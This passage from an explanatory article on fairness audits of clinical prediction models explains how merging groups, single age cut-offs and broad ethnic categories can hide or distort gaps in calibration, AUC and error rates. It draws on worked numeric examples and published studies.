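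The rule about gaps therefore fails for this measure. If the expected calibration error is 8 points for white patients and 0 for the merged non-white group, the gap is 8 points. After the non-white group is split, the three values are 8, 10 and 10, so the gap falls to 2 points even though the split revealed two groups with worse calibration than the white patients.

In *CardioMeta*, the expected calibration error rises from 2.0 points in the youngest age band to 3.1 in the oldest. These values have no sign, so readers cannot tell whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk in each band, or whether merging the bands would cancel the errors. Errors can also cancel between patients in the same bin of predicted risk. Roy and colleagues therefore set the bins in two ways and report whether the results agree. They also report the largest error in any bin, because an average over bins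 can hide one badly calibrated range of risk.

Net benefit has a similar problem. It gives credit for correctly flagged patients and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm, with the size of the penalty depending on the decision threshold. The result is an average over all patients, but which of two strategies has the higher net benefit can differ between groups.

*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) reports that using SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, instead of treating everyone changed net benefit by +0.00345 in women and −0.00160 in men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall change would be about +0.0009. The model therefore looks better when the groups are combined, although treating everyone had the higher net benefit in men.

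### Why the AUC does not average

The AUC compares pairs of patients, and merging two groups creates pairs that neither group had before. Take two groups with two patients each:

| Group | Score of patient with the condition | Score of patient without it | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Merging the two groups gives four pairs of one patient with the condition and one without it. The model ranks three pairs correctly, but it scores the patient with the condition in group 1 (0.4) below the patient without it in group 2 (0.6). The merged AUC is 0.75, which is lower than either group's AUC, so it cannot be an average of them.

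Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove that the merged AUC is a weighted average over all ordered pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself. For each pair, they calculate how often the model scores a case from the first group above a non-case from the second. The weight is the first group's share of all cases multiplied by the second group's share of all non-cases. The groups' own AUCs supply only the terms in which a group is paired with itself. If cases and non-cases are each split equally among ten groups, those terms have 10% of the total weight.

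Merging can also raise the AUC. Suppose a model gives every patient under 65 a score of 0.1 and every older patient a score of 0.9. It cannot rank patients within either age group, so both AUCs are 0.5 (ties count as half). Suppose also that each group has ten patients, and that one younger patient and nine older ones have the condition. Of the 100 pairs of a case and a non-case, 81 match an older case with a younger non-case, and the model ranks all of these correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly and ties on 18, so the merged AUC is 0.90. An auditor could mistake a model that only separates patients under 65 from older ones for a very good one.

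Splitting groups can therefore widen or narrow the AUC gap. If white patients have an AUC of 1 and the auditor merges groups 1 and 2 above as non-white, the gap is 0.25. Splitting them reduces it to zero. This matters for audits such as *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), which uses the AUC gap as its main fairness measure because the gap does not depend on a single decision threshold. A larger gap between coarse groups would not guarantee an equally large gap between finer ones.

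The narrower gap can hide a difference in error rates. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model misses the only case in group 1 and catches the only case in group 2, so the FNRs are 100% and 0%. The merged AUC reflected the difference in scores behind these rates, but the separate AUCs do not. The audit tool built by Roy and colleagues compares AUCs within groups, so its AUC check would miss the difference in error rates, but its comparison of true positive rates would detect it.

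Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a group-level AUC that counts every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, an American equation for predicting cardiovascular disease, using the records of 166,088 people. They also calculated a group-level concordance index, which resembles the AUC but measures whether people who develop the disease sooner receive higher scores.

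| Group | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Group-level concordance index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.767 |

PREVENT seems to work about equally well for everyone when measured by within-group AUC, but the group-level figures differ by up to 0.08. Hispanic and Asian people have the lowest group-level AUCs but the highest group-level concordance indices. This may be because some groups have shorter medical records, which the concordance index accounts for and the AUC does not. The figures show that comparisons across groups matter, but not which groups the equation works less well for.

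### Which measures follow the rule

Statisticians call a measure collapsible when its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, with positive weights that add up to one. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea for measures of treatment effects. If the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population, the measure is "directly collapsible". A weaker property, "logic-respecting", requires only that the overall value lie between the lowest and highest subgroup values. The proof about gaps needs only this weaker property.

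The odds ratio for a merged group can even fall outside the range of its subgroups' odds ratios. In one of their examples, a drug's odds ratio is 0.166 for men and 0.167 for women, but 0.26 for both together.

Some common measures of model performance behave in the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 patients in one group have a condition, and the model flags 80% of patients both with and without it. In a second group, 10 of 100 have the condition, and the model flags 20% of patients both with and without it. Flags are unrelated to illness within each group, so balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% in both. When the groups are merged, the model flags 74 of the 100 patients with the condition and 26 of the 100 without it, so balanced accuracy is 74%.

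The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and log loss is a similar average that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

| Measure | Weights that give the merged value | Can splitting groups narrow the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FNR, sensitivity | Patients with the condition | No |
| FPR, specificity | Patients without the condition | No |
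| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients | No |
| Accuracy, Brier score, log loss, net benefit | All patients | No |
| F1 | Flagged patients plus patients with the condition | No |
| Balanced accuracy | None | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by FPR) | None | Yes |
| Expected calibration error | None | Yes |
| AUC | None | Yes |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* found that when prevalence changes but sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, balanced accuracy and likelihood ratios stay the same, while accuracy, positive predictive value and F1 change. An auditor comparing groups with different prevalence might therefore prefer balanced accuracy, but its value for a coarse group can lie outside the range of the fine groups' values. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids both problems, because the coarse group's value for each is a weighted average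 of the fine groups' values, and neither depends directly on prevalence.

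## What a single age cut-off hides

Ethnicity is usually recorded in categories, but age is recorded as a number, so the auditor decides how finely to divide it. A cut-off at 65 puts adults aged 18 to 64 in one group and everyone older in the other, and each group's single error rate is an average over decades of life. Medical statisticians argued against such splits long before anyone audited prediction models for fairness, and most of their argument also applies to audits.

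### The statistical case against splitting in two

Statisticians call splitting a measurement into two groups dichotomising. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, describe how it affects studies of the relation between an outcome and a measurement such as age or blood pressure. It reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists. Splitting at the median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data. Researchers may also seriously underestimate how much risk varies, because much of the variation lies within each group. People just above and just below the cut-off are treated as very different even though they are nearly the same. Researchers also cannot tell from two group averages whether the relation is curved, because a straight line fits any two points.

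The one-third figure assumes that ages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the outcome changes with age in a straight line. After a split at the median, the average age in the older half is 0.798 standard deviations (exactly √(2/π)) above the overall mean, and the average age in the younger half is the same distance below it. This number is also the correlation between a person's age and the label "older" or "younger", so if age in years has a correlation of r with the outcome, the label has a correlation of only 0.798r, as Cohen (1983) notes. For weak relations, power depends on the number of people multiplied by the square of the correlation. Squaring 0.798 gives 2/π, or 0.637, so a thousand people split into two groups provide about as much power as 637 people whose ages are kept in years, a loss of 36%, or roughly a third.

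The figure depends on those assumptions. If ages are spread evenly instead of following a bell curve, a median split keeps 75% of the information. With a bell curve, a cut-off that puts a fifth of people in the older group keeps 49%, and one that puts a tenth there keeps 34%. If the outcome jumped at the cut-off and was flat on either side, splitting there would lose no information. Altman and Royston see no good reason in general to expect such a jump, or to expect any jump to fall at the median.

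They would rather keep the variable continuous. If researchers want groups, using four or five loses fairly little information, and epidemiologists already tend to prefer several categories to two.

### What carries over to an audit

Altman and Royston were writing about researchers who split a variable before using it to explain or predict illness. An auditor who splits age is doing the same kind of analysis with a different outcome, testing whether age affects how often the model misses patients who have the condition. All four objections therefore apply. The loss of power can be especially serious because only patients with the condition count towards the FNR. An auditor with 5,000 patients may have only 300 cases, and under the bell-curve assumptions a median split reduces the power to that of about 190 cases.

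A model that uses age in years makes the same predictions however coarsely an audit groups patients by age. Splitting a variable inside the model, however, can make it less predictive. Altman and Royston cite a prognostic model for a liver disease that explained 31% more of the variation in outcomes with bilirubin, a blood measurement, kept continuous than with bilirubin split at the median.

Adjusting for a confounding variable after splitting it in two can leave much of its influence in place. An auditor might try to adjust for age by comparing men and women separately under and over 65. If the women over 65 with the condition are on average four years older than the men, and the false negative rate (FNR) rises by half a percentage point with each year of age, the women's FNR in that group will be two points higher because of age alone.

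The FNR for patients over 65 is correct for that group as a whole, and a hospital planning a service for all of them may want exactly that figure. Readers go wrong when they apply it to a particular patient of 66 or 90, or conclude from similar averages in the two age groups that age makes no difference.

### When errors rise steadily with age

Suppose a model's false negative rate (FNR) rises in a straight line from 10% at age 20 to 45% at age 90, and that cases are spread evenly over those ages. With a cut-off at 65, the younger cases have an average age of 42.5 and an FNR of 21.25%. The older cases have an average age of 77.5 and an FNR of 38.75%. The gap between the two groups is 17.5 points, half the 35-point difference between ages 20 and 90.

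Moving the cut-off does not help, because the gap stays at 17.5 points. With a cut-off of 40, for example, the two groups have average ages of 30 and 65 and FNRs of 15% and 32.5%. Raising the cut-off by a year raises both groups' average ages by half a year, so the averages stay 35 years apart.

The two rates are also misleading for individuals. The true chance that the model misses a patient is 32% at age 64 and 33% at age 66, but the audit's rates for their groups are 21% and 39%. The audit also assigns the same rate to patients aged 20 and 64, although their true rates are 22 points apart.

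Cases in a real hospital cluster around certain ages, which usually shrinks the gap further. When the FNR changes linearly with age, the gap equals the slope multiplied by the difference in average age between the two groups of cases. If the ages of the cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, the average ages of the cases above and below the median differ by about 19 years, and the gap is less than 10 points.

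### When errors are high at both ends

A straight line is the kinder case, because any cut-off at least shows that older patients fare worse. Now suppose that the model works best in middle age. It misses 10% of cases at 55 and 40% at both 20 and 90, following a smooth curve:

FNR = 10% + 30% × ((age − 55) ÷ 35)²

With cases again spread evenly, the overall FNR is 20%. What the audit finds depends entirely on the cut-off.

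| Cut-off | FNR, younger | FNR, older | Apparent result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 26.1% | 17.6% | younger worse by 8.6 points |
| 55 | 20.0% | 20.0% | no gap |
| 65 | 18.0% | 23.7% | older worse by 5.7 points |
| 80 | 18.0% | 32.2% | older worse by 14.3 points |

Each year that the cut-off moves away from 55 adds about 0.57 points to the gap, and the direction of the move determines which age group the gap favours. Three honest auditors who tested the same model on the same patients with different cut-offs could report that it disadvantages the young, that it disadvantages the old and that it treats them equally. The model works well for people in their fifties and badly for everyone far from that age, but none of the three would have found this.

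Using more age bands fixes most of this. The next table divides the same 70 years into equal bands and shows the gap in FNR between the highest and lowest bands, along with the share of the variance in FNR across ages that lies between bands, where an audit can detect it.

| Number of bands | Straight line: gap | Straight line: share | Curve: gap | Curve: share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17.5 points | 75% | 0 | 0% |
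| 3 | 23.3 points | 89% | 13.3 points | 49% |
| 4 | 26.3 points | 94% | 15.0 points | 70% |
| 5 | 28.0 points | 96% | 19.2 points | 81% |
| 7 | 30.0 points | 98% | 22.0 points | 90% |
| Real range | 35 points | | 30 points | |

Altman and Royston's remark that four or five groups lose little is right for a straight-line relationship with age, but a curve needs more groups. Even the best single cut-offs for the curve, near ages 30 and 80, would each put only 31% of the variance between the two groups.

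Wide age bands can still hide differences between narrower age groups. Regoli and colleagues give the example of a lender that treats people under 30 and people over 60 equally on average, while applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

An audit that keeps age in years can still miss a U-shaped relationship between age and performance if it uses a correlation or a logistic regression. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) uses logistic regression to analyse performance by age and acknowledges this limit.

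### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results

Most conventional cut-offs are round numbers or are taken from earlier studies. Altman and Royston accept both, and the median, as better than trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most convincing result. They say nobody should ever do this, because it runs a high risk of a significant finding due to chance, exaggerates the difference between the groups and gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, likewise found that a cut-off derived from the data leads to serious bias.

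Suppose a model misses 20% of cases at every age, so the true gap between age groups is zero, and an auditor has 300 cases. Two candidate age cut-offs split these cases into three groups of 100, from youngest to oldest. Chance alone will produce some gap in the miss rate between the cases below and above each cut-off.

| Cut-off the auditor reports | Average size of the reported gap |
| --- | --- |
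| One fixed in advance | 3.9 points |
| Whichever gives the larger gap | 5.3 points |
| Whichever gives the smaller gap | 2.5 points |

Having a choice of cut-offs also raises the chance of a false alarm. When there is no real gap, an auditor testing at the usual 5% level will still find one in 5% of audits if the cut-off is fixed in advance, and in about 9% if a gap at either of two cut-offs counts. With dozens of candidate ages, both problems get worse.

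Medical statisticians worried mainly about the middle row, because researchers usually want to find an effect. A developer auditing their own model has a reason to prefer the bottom row. When the FNR is U-shaped across age, they can get that result without relying on chance, because a cut-off at 55 hides a real 30-point range. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of keeping the same fairness metric, searching through groupings until some show no difference, and then presenting those as evidence that the algorithm is unbiased. It classes this as a form of p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis in different ways until the result looks right.

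The choice of groups can affect an audit's result even when it is made in good faith. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) evaluated a single model in 28 ways, varying decisions such as how to form the groups. The difference in equalised odds changed markedly across these evaluations, and the grouping could consistently mask unequal treatment of minority groups. The proposed safeguard is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all reasonable combinations of choices and publish all the results.

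Fixing the cut-off before looking at the results prevents chance patterns in the data from influencing the choice, so the confidence interval remains valid. But the cut-off can still be a poor one. An auditor who chose 55 in advance would still find no gap in the U-shaped example.

Reporting several cut-offs gives readers more information. If the auditor publishes FNRs and case numbers for cut-offs at both 40 and 65, readers can subtract the cases under 40 and over 65 from the total and find that the model misses 26% of cases in the youngest group, 24% in the oldest and only 11% in between. The younger group also has the higher FNR at the 40 cut-off, while the older group has the higher FNR at the 65 cut-off. Apart from chance, this cannot happen if the FNR only rises or only falls with age, so these two results alone suggest that it falls and then rises.

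Raff and colleagues propose measuring the largest gap at any cut-off. This measure is biased upwards for the same reason as the middle row of the table. In a small audit, the auditor needs to compare it with the largest gap that chance would produce, which can be estimated by repeatedly shuffling the ages among the cases.

### Correcting a model at one age

Developers sometimes correct a model using the same cut-off they use to audit it. In the straight-line example, a developer could close the gap at 65 by flagging more older patients, until the FNR at every age over 65 had fallen by 17.5 points. Both groups would then have an FNR of 21.25%, but the FNR would be 32.5% just below 65 and 15% just above it. An audit at 65 would not detect this new gap, in which the younger patients are worse off.

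Raff and colleagues found something similar in the German Credit data. Their method grows decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions. Each candidate question ranks higher if it helps to predict the outcome and lower if it reveals the protected attribute. They trained one tree with age split at 25 as the protected attribute and another with age in years, then measured gaps in the average predicted score.

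| What the tree protected | Gap at 25 | Largest gap at any cut-off | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.8 points | not reported | 68.9% |
| The split at 25 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | 69.9% |
| Age in years | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 69.6% |

Protecting the split at 25 left a gap at some other age more than twice as large as the one at 25. Protecting age in years did better at every age, even 25. Raff and colleagues argue that this happens because a tree required only to balance people under and over 25 can still discriminate at nearby ages, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30, and this "border" discrimination then carries over to new data.

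The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a limited test of it. The dataset has only 1,000 people, 70% of whom had good credit, so a tree that gave everybody the same answer would be 70% accurate and perfectly fair. Both protected trees were close to that. On the much larger Heritage Health data, the largest gap after protecting the split at 65 was 0.01 points, so no border effect appeared. The gaps are also differences in average scores, and the experiment does not show how large the effect would be on the FNR of a clinical model.

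### Missed cases in audits with several age bands

When a clinical audit reports several age bands, readers can work out what a single cut-off would have hidden. The clearest figures come from *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, which tested a model for detecting obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays. For each age band, the paper gives sensitivity, specificity and the number of X-rays from patients with the disease. The row for everyone under 65 is the weighted average of the three bands above it.

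| Age | X-rays with the disease | FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–44 | 55 | 70% | 8% |
| 45–54 | 71 | 54% | 14% |
| 55–64 | 255 | 32% | 26% |
| All under 65 | 381 | 42% | 17% |
| 65–74 | | 24% | 40% |

The model missed more than two thirds of the cases in the youngest band. But two thirds of the cases under 65 were in people aged 55 to 64, so the false negative rate (FNR) for everyone under 65 is only 42%. Performance above 75 did not differ significantly from performance at 65 to 74. An audit with a single cut-off at 65 would therefore have found a gap of roughly 18 points, although the gap between the youngest band and the 65-to-74 band was 46 points. The 95% confidence interval for the youngest band's FNR is wide, from 54% to 85%, but even its lower end is well above 42%.

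The model flagged few young people, healthy or ill, and many older ones, so false alarms were more common among older people and missed cases more common among young people. A single decision threshold tends to produce this pattern when risk rises with age, so the pattern alone does not show that the model performs badly on young people's X-rays.

In one dementia model, a single cut-off at 65 might have completely hidden a high miss rate among the youngest patients. Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, used data on 47,017 patients from American Alzheimer's research centres. Their model compares each patient with the 100 most similar patients whose diagnosis is known. It missed 32.2% of cases at ages 18 to 44, 12.4% at 45 to 65 and 13.4% above 65. Dementia is rare before 45, so if the two younger bands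 were merged, most of their cases would come from the 45 to 65 band. If the youngest band supplied 5% of the merged cases, the merged false negative rate would be 13.4%, the same as for patients above 65.

In Ez-zizi and colleagues' own analysis of three age bands, the youngest band's sensitivity was 0.78 times that of the oldest, just outside their tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25. They treat this result as exploratory, and the interval for the youngest band's FNR is wide, from 18% to 43%. A two-group audit split at 65 would still have detected the difference in FPR, which was 21% above 65 and between 10% and 12% in both younger bands.

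In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found an even larger age gap. They trained models on answers to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a very large American telephone survey, to identify people who had already had a heart attack. With one decision threshold for everyone, sensitivity differed by 12.8 points between men and women and by 59.7 points between age bands.

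Sensitivity was not reported for each band, but it was 83.8% overall, so the best band's must have been between 83.8% and 100%. Given the gap between the bands, the worst band's sensitivity was between 24% and 40%. The model therefore missed at least 60% of heart attacks in that band, compared with 16% overall. The worst band was probably the youngest, where heart attacks are rare, so its high false negative rate would have had little effect on the combined rate if it had been merged with an older band. Using a separate decision threshold for each band reduced the gap to 7.3 percentage points, but specificity fell from 68% to 56%.

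Sometimes a single cut-off hides very little. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models in predicting 72-h emergency department unscheduled return visits* tested a model on 42,958 visits. Its accuracy was 83.9% at ages 18 to 40, 79.9% at 41 to 65 and 66.4% above 65. Merging the two younger bands gives 82.0%, so a cut-off at 65 would show a gap of 15.6 points, compared with 17.5 between the youngest and oldest bands. The gaps are similar because most of the drop occurs above 65. The FNR was between 17% and 20% in every band, and the drop in accuracy came from false positives. The FPR, calculated from the published figures, was 16%, 20% and 39% from the youngest band to the oldest.

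Small audits can produce almost any pattern across age bands by chance. The baseline model in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* missed 6 of 16 cases under 30, 10 of 29 between 30 and 50, and 4 of 9 over 50. Those FNRs of 38%, 34% and 44% look like a shallow U. A single cut-off at 30 would give a gap of less than one percentage point between the younger and older groups, while a cut-off at 50 would give a gap of nine. But if the model had caught one more patient over 50, that band would have had the lowest FNR.

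### Ranking and calibration at different ages

Many audits compare AUCs instead of missed cases, which makes the effect of merging age groups harder to work out. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) present a model that uses the first six hours of data to predict death in hospital within 30 days. They developed it on MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 9,806 patients.

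| Age | Patients | Died | AUC | Average predicted risk minus death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.95 | +0.4 points |
| 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.90 | 0.0 points |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.88 | −0.5 points |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 points |

The AUC falls by 0.10 from the youngest band to the oldest. The team treated an AUC more than 0.03 below the overall 0.90 as a signal for concern, and only the oldest band fell that far. The table doesn't show whether a single cut-off at 65 would have triggered the same signal, because the older group's AUC would also depend on how the model ranks patients in their seventies against patients in their eighties.

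The errors in the last column can be averaged across age bands, weighted by the number of patients. With a single cut-off at 65, the average error would have been +0.2 points for patients under 65 and −0.4 points for those 65 and over. None of the four age bands has a much larger error, so a binary audit would have missed little about average calibration.

An audit with only two age groups can't show whether performance varies within each group. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* split 77,481 visits at age 65, found an AUC of 0.81 in both groups and described performance as stable across age groups. Performance may be stable, but those figures don't show how well the model ranks patients over 80, the group that stood out in intensive care.

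In a model of diabetes risk, performance dropped at a later age and more suddenly. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 15,685 people from a national health examination survey, using eight predictors that need no blood test, and tested it on 1,285,783 BRFSS respondents. The AUC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39, 0.728 at 40 to 59 and 0.607 at 60 and over. A cut-off at 60 would have isolated the oldest group, but a cut-off at 40 would have merged it with the slightly larger group aged 40 to 59, for whom the model worked much better.

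Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. It reports confidence intervals for men and women that are far from overlapping, yet finds no significant difference between them. The age result is probably large enough to hold despite this, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

AUC can fall with age for reasons other than poor modelling of older patients. In *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) give two reasons to expect a fall. Risk may vary less among older people, which makes them harder to rank. Age is also a strong predictor, so comparing people of similar age removes much of the information the model relies on. This also makes AUCs from age bands of different widths hard to compare, because age differences help the model more in a 30-year band than in a ten-year one.

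Kartoun and colleagues tested two established scores on three large datasets. One was the Pooled Cohort Equations, which American guidelines recommend for deciding who should consider cholesterol-lowering drugs. Among 1.76 million White women in the largest dataset, the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC, was 0.655 at ages 40 to 49 and 0.580 at ages 70 to 79.

Calibration followed a different pattern and was worst at both ends of the age range, much as in the invented U-shaped model. The team measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 when risk differs between patients as much as the score predicts, and lower when the score exaggerates the differences. The slope was 0.577 at ages 40 to 49 and 0.474 at 70 to 79, but above 0.7 in the two decades between. A cut-off at 60 would have put one poorly calibrated decade and one better one in each group, so the two groups' slopes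 could easily have looked alike.

The other score, CHARGE-AF, predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its slope fell steadily, from 1.22 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.42 at 85 to 90. Comparing two age groups would probably have shown this decline, but would have been less likely to show that the score understates the differences in risk among the youngest patients and more than doubles them among the oldest.

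## What broad ethnic categories hide

If an age group is too wide, an auditor can usually use patients' ages in years instead, but a hospital may record ethnicity only as a broad category. American records, for example, usually describe both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such categories also hide differences in how well clinical models work.

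### Twenty-six groups in one emergency department

The data cover 418,000 visits by about 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At registration, patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian - Chinese". Movva and colleagues sorted the patients into four coarse groups and 26 fine ones. Patients who chose only a broad category formed their own fine group.

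| Coarse group | Visits | Share with only the broad category | Other fine groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 244,093 | 92% | Brazilian, Eastern European, Portuguese, Russian, other European |
| Black | 92,168 | 83% | African, Cape Verdean, Caribbean |
| Hispanic or Latino | 35,205 | 9% | Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan, Mexican, Salvadoran, Colombian, Honduran, Cuban, Central American, South American |
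| Asian | 18,321 | 39% | Chinese, Indian, Korean, Southeast Asian |

The team looked at predictions of three outcomes. About 45% of visits led to a hospital admission, and about 6% led to a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. After about 3% of visits, the patient came back to the emergency department within 72 hours.

Two of the five risk scores, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART), were established scores that need little more than vital signs and age. The other three were logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which the team trained on 64 facts about each visit. These included earlier illnesses, the main complaint and the urgency score assigned by a nurse, but not ethnicity.

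For each group, the team calculated the FNR, the FPR, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC summarises how positive predictive value changes as the decision threshold moves to catch more cases. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, so it tends to be lower in groups where the outcome is rarer.

For the three trained models, the next table shows how many of the four coarse groups contained at least one fine group whose result differed significantly from the whole coarse group's.

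| Measure | Admission | Critical outcome | Return visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNR | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| FPR | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AUC | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AUPRC | 3 | 2 | 3 |

That makes 34 of 48 combinations, even though the team multiplied every p-value by 312, the number of comparisons it made. The low count for missed critical outcomes may only reflect small samples. At the overall rate of 6%, the 774 visits by Korean patients would include about 46 critical outcomes, too few to estimate the FNR precisely.

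The uncertainty in these results is probably larger than the tests assume. Movva and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting the same visits into training and test data 1,000 times. This measures how much a result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with a new set of patients. For NEWS and CART, which need no training, they used the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new datasets from the original with replacement. This comes closer to imitating a new set of patients. With the bootstrap, at least one fine group still stood out in 22 of 48 combinations for NEWS and 32 of 48 for CART. Most of the NEWS differences were in the FPR and AUPRC, and only one was in the FNR.

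Calibration also varied. For 8 of the 12 pairs of coarse group and outcome, at least one fine group had a significantly different expected calibration error. This evidence is weaker because chance alone makes that measure larger in small groups.

### Variation within groups and between them

A statistically significant difference can be small, so Movva and colleagues also compared the sizes of the differences. For each measure and outcome, they calculated the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) across the four coarse groups. They then did the same across the fine groups within each coarse group and averaged the four results.

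An invented example shows the calculation for the FNR. Each coarse group contains two fine groups with equal numbers of cases.

| Coarse group | FNR of its two fine groups | Coarse FNR | Standard deviation within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% and 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| 2 | 20% and 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| 3 | 21% and 27% | 24% | 3 points |
| 4 | 25% and 27% | 26% | 1 point |

The rates for the four broad ethnic groups have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The standard deviation within each group averages 3 points, so an audit that compares only the broad groups would miss the larger source of variation.

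In the Boston data, variation within coarse groups was larger than variation between them for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. Most earlier work on ethnic fairness in clinical models had looked only at variation between coarse groups.

The averages give every fine group the same weight, so the 250 Cuban patients count as much as the 4,169 Puerto Rican patients. A calculation weighted by number of cases, like the variance split in "What merging groups does to an error rate", could give a very different answer, above all for White patients. For example, if one fine group has 92% of a coarse group's cases and an FNR of 30%, and the other has 8% of the cases and an FNR of 40%, the standard deviation is 5 points with equal weights but 2.7 points with weights by size. Equal weights are better for checking whether any group fares badly, while weights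 by size are better for measuring how much ethnicity matters to the typical patient.

Small groups also produce extreme rates by chance, which inflates the variation within coarse groups. To check for this, the team randomly sampled the coarse groups down to the average size of the fine groups, then recalculated the variation between coarse groups. It was still smaller than the variation within coarse groups in the same 9 pairs.

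The check helps but may not remove all of the effect. One fine group, White patients who gave no narrower category, has nearly 225,000 visits, which raises the average to about 15,000. Half of the fine groups have fewer than 1,600 visits, and rates in groups that small vary by chance much more than rates in a sample of average size. The figure of 9 out of 12 is therefore less certain than the finding that some fine groups differ from their coarse groups.

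### Why the same model works differently

Movva and colleagues correlated each fine group's size with the model's performance on it, to test the common explanation that models perform poorly on minority groups because the training data included too few of their members. Size was not significantly correlated with any of the four performance measures for admissions or critical outcomes, but for return visits it was correlated with two, the AUPRC and the FPR. With only 26 groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 would not reach significance, so size may still have a modest effect. But the trained models reached their best AUC with about 30% of the data, which also suggests that more patients of the same kind would not have helped much.

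Outcome rates explained more of the variation in performance. Across the 26 groups, the share of patients with the outcome had correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 with the AUPRC, FPR and FNR. Several of the groups with unusual performance, including Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, also had unusual outcome rates.

Brazilian patients, whom the team counted as White, show how this happens. The hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of their admissions but raised fewer false alarms. The invented figures below show the same pattern. In this example, the model gives every patient a risk of either 70% or 20%, all the risks are exactly right, and the decision threshold is 50%.

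| | All White patients | Brazilian patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a 70% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Admissions | 450 | 300 |
| Missed admissions | 100 | 160 |
| FNR | 22% | 53% |
| Patients not admitted | 550 | 700 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| FPR | 27% | 9% |

Fewer Brazilian patients are at high risk, so a larger share of those who need a bed come from the large low-risk group, which the model never flags. Because fewer patients are at high risk, the model also flags fewer people by mistake.

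Movva and colleagues say that the model under-predicts Brazilian patients' risk. This may be true, but the error rates do not prove it, because exact risk predictions can produce the same rates. If the predictions are too low, a developer can correct them. If they are already right, the developer has to choose between accepting the higher false negative rate and lowering the decision threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

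An audit of White patients as a single group could not have detected any of this. Brazilian patients made 1,466 visits, or 0.6% of all visits by White patients. Even if the model had missed all their admissions, the FNR for White patients would have risen by less than 0.6 points.

Outcome rates cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUC also varied between fine groups and did not correlate with those rates. The team therefore compared the patients' illnesses, testing nearly 150,000 combinations of fine group and diagnosis code. Each ratio in the table compares a fine group with everyone else in its coarse group.

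| Fine group | Diagnosis | How many times as common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian | Underactive thyroid | 2.9 |
| Chinese | Chronic hepatitis B | 2.5 |
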